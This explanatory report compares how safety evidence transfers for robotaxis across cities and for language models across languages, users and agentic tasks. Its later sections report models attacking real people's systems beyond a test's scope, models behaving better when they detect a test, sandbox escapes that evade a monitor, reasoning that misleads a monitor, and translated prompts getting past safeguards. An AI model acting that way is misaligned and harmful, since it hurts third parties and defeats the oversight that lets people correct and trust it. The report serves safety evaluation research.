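| 90 | 3.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The first row applies to *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), which trains driving models in two simulated towns and evaluates them in two others. The design is careful because the researchers never use the test towns to train a model or choose between versions. But even perfect results in both test towns would not rule out the models failing in most towns.

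The number of miles in each city matters too, because a pass means little if an unsafe system would probably pass as well. If the test has a chance *d* of catching an unsafe city, the limit becomes

**f ≤ about 3 / (n × d)**

Wayve logged over 10,000 hours in its first 90 cities, which at an average of 20 miles an hour is about 200,000 miles, or 2,200 per city. Even a system with injury crashes at ten times the average human benchmark would have a 92% chance of covering 2,200 miles without one. Finishing all 90 cities without an injury crash would therefore limit the share of cities where the system is that dangerous to only about 41%, compared with 3.3% if the test always caught such a system. The limit would be weaker still because a specialist was there to prevent crashes.

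A more informative test needs far more driving, and it also has to avoid failing good systems by bad luck. The earlier Austin test allows two injury crashes in 1.9 million miles. A system with one fifth of the human injury rate has an 87% chance of passing it in one such city but only about a 1% chance of passing in all 30. Allowing eight injury crashes in 4.4 million miles raises the chance of passing in all 30 to about 92%, but requires 133 million miles in total, roughly half of what Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026.

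A large operator could therefore test each city for injuries, but for deaths even the shortest possible test would take more than 8 billion miles across 30 cities.

After 30 cities pass, up to one city in ten could still be unsafe, so an operator that opened in 100 more without testing might put riders at risk in ten of them. Lowering that limit to 1% would require passes in 299 cities. The United States has only a few hundred cities with more than 100,000 people, so a company that wanted that much assurance would have to test in most of them.

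Testing in a set of random cities would still help an assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference, because it could replace a judgment about similarity with a measurement. Suppose a city passes only if the system is at least as safe there as in its home city. Thirty passes would support about 90% confidence that the system will be at least as safe in a new city as in its home city. In the earlier example on deaths, 90% confidence did not reduce the driving needed compared with ignoring the home city's record, while 99% confidence reduced it by 58 million miles.

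### Why the cities tested so far are not a random sample

The 3/*n* rule works only if the tested cities resemble a random draw from the cities the claim covers. Operators choose the cities and routes, as with Waymo's five areas, and presumably favor those they expect their cars to handle. A company could also return to a difficult city after a software update and report only the second visit.

Selection can also favor harder places. In City AM's *Wayve*, the company says London has 20 times as much changing construction as San Francisco and ten times as many pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, so it is learning on "the hardest use case first". Success in London would be stronger evidence than success in a random city if every later city were easier in all respects, but cities are difficult in different ways. London has more pedestrians than Denver and less snow. Wayve's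 own fleet also collects training data in London, so good driving there doesn't test generalization.

Of Wayve's first 90 cities, 62% were new to its test fleet, but the company already had some partner data for many of these. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, had no prior data and so were new to the model. If the model had passed a reliable test in each of 13 randomly chosen cities of that kind, the upper limit on the share of such cities where it would fail would be 21%. With Wayve's later total of 219 cities, the limit would fall to 1.4%, so the program could provide valuable evidence if Wayve published its results and chose the cities fairly.

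Neighboring cities also tend to share traffic laws, road design and climate, so 20 cities in one country are weaker evidence about another country than 20 unrelated cities would be. For a claim about a new country, it is better to count the countries tested than the cities. If the tested cities were spread over 15 randomly chosen countries and the model passed in all of them, the share of countries where it fails could still be as high as about 18%.

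Once a company trains its driving model on recordings from a city, that city is no longer a fair test of future versions. Those versions may well drive better in new cities, but testing that requires cities kept out of training.

A regulator could avoid much of this by choosing cities and routes at random from a published list and requiring the company to report every result for a fixed version of the software. The company would still need permission to drive in each place, and the claim would cover only cities on the list.

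### What the road records leave out

In September 2026, Wayve (2026) and Uber launched supervised rides in London. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human in them, and that nobody has used the country's new permit for driverless services. The human's presence therefore doesn't prove that the model needs one, but it means the London service adds no rider-only miles.

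Tesla does run cars without anyone at the wheel. In July, it cited more than 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This would be weak evidence even if "notable" included every injury crash, because at Austin's benchmark rate, human drivers would have a 29% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

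Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 driverless crashes in federal reports over nearly 2 million miles through September, including three a month from May to July (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Tesla must therefore not count some reportable crashes as "notable". The overall rate is about 12 crashes per million miles, roughly twice the rate Jang found for Waymo. However, chance alone could put Tesla's rate anywhere from about 8 to 18, and the two fleets may have driven in quite different conditions.

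| Company | Driving disclosed | Split by city? | Safety results announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million rider-only miles | Yes, for five areas | Crash rates by area |
| Tesla | Nearly 2 million driverless miles | No | No "notable" incidents in 380,000 miles |
| Wayve | Over 10,000 supervised hours in its first 90 cities | No | No crash or takeover rates |

Without mileage by city, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla's crash rate varies between cities. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months of service, but whether that is a good or bad result depends on how far the cars had driven.

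Tesla's record also includes some human driving. Motorhead found five robotaxi crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, three of them since the company removed its safety monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. A new city with more confusing streets could therefore raise the crash rate because the cars would need help more often, even if they never hit anything while the model was driving.

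Wayve may already have the best data on how much performance varies between cities. Specialists take over far more often than cars crash, so a few thousand miles per city could be enough to measure the takeover rate. With 90 cities, the 95% interval for the spread between them could be as narrow as 0.87 to 1.17 times the estimate, compared with 0.6 to 2.9 times with five cities. The spread in takeovers may not match the spread in crashes, but publishing the takeovers and hours for each city would give outsiders a much better idea of how much the next city is likely to differ from the others.

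## Does safety evidence about language models transfer across languages, users and applications?

Safety evidence about language models, the programs behind chatbots, transfers only in part. Developers have a problem much like a robotaxi operator's, because they test a model on some requests and then release it to people who make different ones. Models tested in recent studies were usually less safe outside English, and several took actions during long tasks that they classified as harmful when researchers asked about them directly. Testing a model costs far less than test driving, but the newest models often detect that they are being tested, so their good behavior in tests is weaker evidence about real use.

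### From miles to requests

A language model's operating area is its mix of languages, users, tasks and tools, and its equivalent of a crash rate is the rate of harmful or wrong responses.

| Driving | Language models |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The languages, users, tasks and tools that the developer designed for |
| Target operational domain | The ones the model actually meets, with how often each occurs |
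| Exposure mix | The share of requests in each language, from each kind of user and for each task |
| Conditional rate | The share of harmful or wrong responses within one of these conditions |
| Rider-only miles | Work the model does without a person checking each step |

As with cars, a language model's overall failure rate is the sum of its failure rates under each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests in English and 1% in other languages. If 95% of requests are in English, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%. If the developer then launches the same model where only 20% of requests are in English, the rate is 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 1% = 0.82%, almost six times as high. The developer could have predicted this by reweighting the two rates if it had measured both, but if it had tested only in English, it would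 have measured 0.1% and had no way to know the rate in other languages.

Rare failures in language models are as hard to rule out by testing as rare crashes. By the zero-event rule, if a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 300 per million. A service that answers 10 million requests a day could then have about 3,000 failures a day. If the 10,000 prompts were divided evenly among ten languages, the upper limit for any single language would be ten times as high.

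Translation makes a test set look larger than it is. A tester who translates 1,000 English prompts into nine other languages has 10,000 test cases, but they cover only 1,000 situations. If the English set leaves out a dangerous kind of request, so do all the translations.

### How much safety varies by language

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that researchers in 2023 translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for training, and found that the translated prompts got past one widely used model's safeguards 79% of the time. The rate for the original English prompts was under 1%.

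More recent tests have found smaller gaps between languages. The largest official comparison is a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human annotators judged whether each response was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and the rate in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the rate in English.

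English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. Low-resource languages didn't have all the worst results either. On jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's safeguards), acceptability fell to around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. The two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, so evidence about one model in a language may be a poor guide to another model, just as Waymo's record in San Francisco was a poor guide to Cruise's.

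The averages also depend on the exercise's mix of prompts. In the full set, 251 of the 699 prompts (36%) were jailbreak attempts. A model that responded acceptably to 50% of jailbreak attempts and 95% of other prompts would score 79% on that mix. If jailbreak attempts were 1% of real requests, the same model would score almost 95% on those requests.

Errors in judging responses can create or hide differences between languages. Researchers often use a second language model as the judge because it is much cheaper than people. Vij and colleagues found that such a judge disagreed with their annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the judge marked it acceptable. These errors lower the measured rate of harmful responses by different amounts in different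 languages, much as crashes that never reach the police lower measured crash rates by different amounts in different places.

A smaller study found a clear gap between English and other languages, but the gap is hard to judge. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 75 prompts in English and five other languages. None of the English responses were unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. If the English rate had also been 9.3%, the probability of getting 75 safe responses would have been less than one in a thousand. But a machine translated the prompts, and another small model labeled the responses. One of the highest rates, 24% for one type of prompt in Yoruba, is based on six responses labeled unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker checked.

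Similar languages can have quite different safety results. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared three models in six languages and found the most stable safety behavior in Hindi and Marathi. In Gujarati and Kannada, more than 45% of attacks on one model succeeded. The paper concludes that consistency drops as a language gets farther from English, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gujarati belongs to the same branch of the Indo-European family as Hindi and Marathi. The amount of training text might matter more. A developer who argued that Hindi results applied to Gujarati because the languages are similar would have been wrong about that model.

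*IndicSafe* (2026) reports an apparently much larger failure, with safety judgments for the same prompt agreeing in only 12.8% of cases across 12 South Asian languages. Agreement can be this low even when most responses are safe. If it requires the same judgment in all 12 languages, a model that gave safe responses to 84% of prompts in each language would reach only about 12% (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12), provided its unsafe responses in one language were unrelated to those in the others. The low agreement still means that passing a prompt in one language is weak evidence of passing it in another.

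### The same words from different people

Whether a response is safe can depend on the user. An explanation of the largest safe dose of a painkiller may help a nurse but endanger someone in a mental health crisis. A test prompt that doesn't identify the user can't distinguish these cases, so its result is an average over whatever users the testers had in mind. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* treats the users, environment and conditions as part of any safety claim about a deployed AI system.

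A large log of conversations doesn't help if it leaves out the relevant users. A million conversations with adult programmers don't show how often a model fails with teenagers, just as a million miles on dry roads don't show how often a car crashes in snow. Users' age, expertise and health are also harder to observe than weather, since many users never mention them.

The right response can depend on where users live. For the joint exercise, Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under Canadian law and norms, some prompts intended to test malicious use no longer tested it. Local law can also change how a car should respond, as with school buses in Texas and California.

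Many bilingual people also mix languages within a message, and a test that uses one language at a time does not cover such messages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which models handled the same content differently when the writer switched between languages.

IndicSafe found that some models refused harmless requests too often in low-resource scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe content. A developer could reduce the rate of harmful responses in Tamil by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, and an evaluation that counted only harmful responses would show this as an improvement.

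### From answering questions to taking actions

A language model works as an agent when it carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can do harm before it writes a final answer, so a test of its answers covers only part of the risk.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models in seven languages and measured separately how often they used a tool to fetch web pages for harmful requests and how often they then gave harmful answers. On average, the models used the tool for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in other languages, and the rate was higher in other languages for every model. If the share of tool uses followed by harmful answers stayed constant, that difference alone would raise the number of harmful answers by 44%.

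Changing only the language of the fetched page did not consistently increase harm, but requiring models to answer in the page's language raised it from 50.3% to 57.4% across four models, mainly in Chinese and Hindi. By separating these steps, a developer can see which measurements to repeat, just as the developer of a driving system can by counting cut-ins separately from crashes.

Responses can also be harmless for reasons that won't last. The study found that some harmless responses were real refusals, while others cited language difficulties or were unusable. If a newer version of the model is more fluent in Hindi, the refusals may continue, but poor Hindi will no longer prevent harmful responses.

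The most direct evidence on whether safety in conversation carries over to long tasks comes from an accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected to the test.

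In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed that case with simulated tools. During a long task, software periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. The AISI researchers added evidence to this summary that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

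As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run. It didn't usually stop until the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

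Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A questionnaire about right and wrong is therefore poor evidence of how a model will act ten hours into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test this. They also built the experiment around a situation where a model was already known to fail, so its attack rates don't apply to ordinary work.

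### New instructions, safeguards and training

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. The multilingual exercise combined its jailbreak prompts and the system instructions in a single message, so its jailbreak results may differ for a product that keeps the two apart, even in the same language. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that instructions about scope would often be in the system prompt or the user's message instead of the summary they edited. The 3 failures in 25 show that an instruction can make a failure less common without eliminating it, but not how common the failure would be if the instruction were placed elsewhere.

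The safeguards around a model are also part of the product. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on their pre-release tests, Anthropic explains that the two are the same model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks the relevant ones and is available only to a few trusted partners. A low rate of harmful biology answers from Fable 5 could come entirely from the safeguards, in which case it would not be evidence about Mythos 5.

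Fine-tuning, which is further training on a company's own examples, changes the model, so the old test results describe a different one. The same was true of the Boston driving model's record after the model practiced on Singapore's maps. Even if the examples have nothing to do with safety, the company can't tell from the old results whether the new version still refuses the requests the old one refused. It can, however, rerun the old tests on the new version, which takes far less time than driving another million miles.

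### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It matters for transfer because a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look safer in tests than it is in use.

It has become very common for language models to consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs.

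A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility, and a stricter measure from the Mythos 5.2 system card, which counts only cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice, is lower. Investigators using tools that read a model's internal states found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites this measure, mainly criticizes Anthropic for not reporting which way those choices went or how much they changed the results.

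In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold more generally, a model update can change how well test results transfer even when the test stays the same.

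A model's awareness of being tested can be treated as another condition in the exposure mix. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of tasks it identifies as likely tests and on 1% of other tasks. If it identifies 96% of evaluation tasks but only 20% of real tasks as likely tests, its failure rate is 0.136% in evaluation and 0.82% in use, about six times as high.

A model's awareness of being tested also reduces the effective size of the test. A thousand runs without a failure would normally indicate a failure rate of at most 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 40 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%. Even those 40 may be unusual, since something about them kept the model from noticing the test.

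A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four more incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was not. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to judge that the environment was real.

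Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 case as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do so against a real target.

A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more readily, while one that thinks somebody is examining its conduct may hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of the second effect in Opus 5.5. They think its clean result might be partly due to its greater awareness of possible safety tests. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If an evaluator reports only that a model "was aware of the test", readers can't tell whether the measured failure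 rate is too high or too low.

Because tests before release can't be fully trusted, developers can also monitor models in use, but a monitor's success with earlier models is weak evidence of how well it will catch newer ones. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, according to 凤凰网科技. The rate for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the task, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

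A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that also reads it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Monitoring also may not carry over between languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites research in which reading a model's reasoning became less reliable across a range of languages.

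### Where the analogy with driving breaks down

Miles are an imperfect but standard measure of exposure for cars, while language models have no agreed unit. Counting by request, conversation, completed task or hour of work gives different rates, and one of the runs behind Anthropic's incidents could last 34 hours. The rate depends just as much on which records are included. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 43 runs per million transcripts. Its wider search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents, involving seven runs, or about 0.015 runs per million.

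The second figure is about 3,000 times lower because the wider search included vast numbers of transcripts in which nothing similar could have happened. Neither figure measures the risk in a comparable exercise. To estimate that risk, an analyst would have to count only runs in which a model had a hacking task, an open internet connection and no such safeguards. AISI's 9 in 43 is closer to such a rate, although it covers one model in a different set of exercises.

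Some users search for a model's weaknesses, whereas traffic doesn't search for a car's. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That person can then publish the prompt that worked. Requests that use it could rise from almost zero to thousands a day, so any assumed limit on how much more common a condition becomes in a new area would fail. For deliberate misuse, the effort a determined person needs to get past a safeguard is a more useful measure than the average failure rate.

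The third difference is that language models have no settled human benchmark. For a robotaxi, the alternative is usually a human driver on the same streets, and analysts argue only about how to count that driver's crashes. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would be worse than a doctor who is wrong 1% of the time but better than a guess that is wrong 20% of the time. Multilingual studies mostly compare a model with itself in English rather than with these alternatives, which can show that Korean users get less protection than English-speaking users but not whether either group gets enough.

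### What language models make easier

Testers can run as many copies of a language model in parallel as they can pay for, without putting anyone on a road at risk. A developer could therefore run three million varied prompts before launch, and if none produced a failure, that would limit the failure rate on that mix to about one per million. Judging the responses is harder. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 1% of good responses, people would have 30,000 false alarms to review. If it missed some bad responses, as the judge in the multilingual exercise did, the test could record no failures even though some had occurred.

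Testers can also replay a situation and change one fact at a time, unlike a crash on a real street, which happens once and has one outcome. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack on its own after identifying the environment as real. When researchers reran the episode from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most runs, so the harmless ending may have been luck. Learning from near misses in this way partly makes up for how rarely serious failures happen.

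Logs of real use are another advantage. Within days of opening in a new country, a developer can count the requests in each language and for each kind of task, instead of inferring the exposure mix from traffic surveys. But logs don't show what users did after the model responded. Searches of logs can also miss relevant transcripts, as Anthropic's first search did when it missed a set with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident.

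Outsiders usually can't check the logs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that the company with the best information about exposure may also have an interest in the result. A developer could still publish its failure rates by language, along with the number of responses, how it judged them and the share in which the model suspected a test. Before testing a new language, it could also predict the failure rate from the languages already tested, then publish how far off the prediction was.

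Such a record would grow quickly, because adding a language takes translators and native-speaking judges rather than millions of miles of driving. With ten accurately measured languages, the 95% interval for the spread between them would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, much narrower than the interval for five cities.
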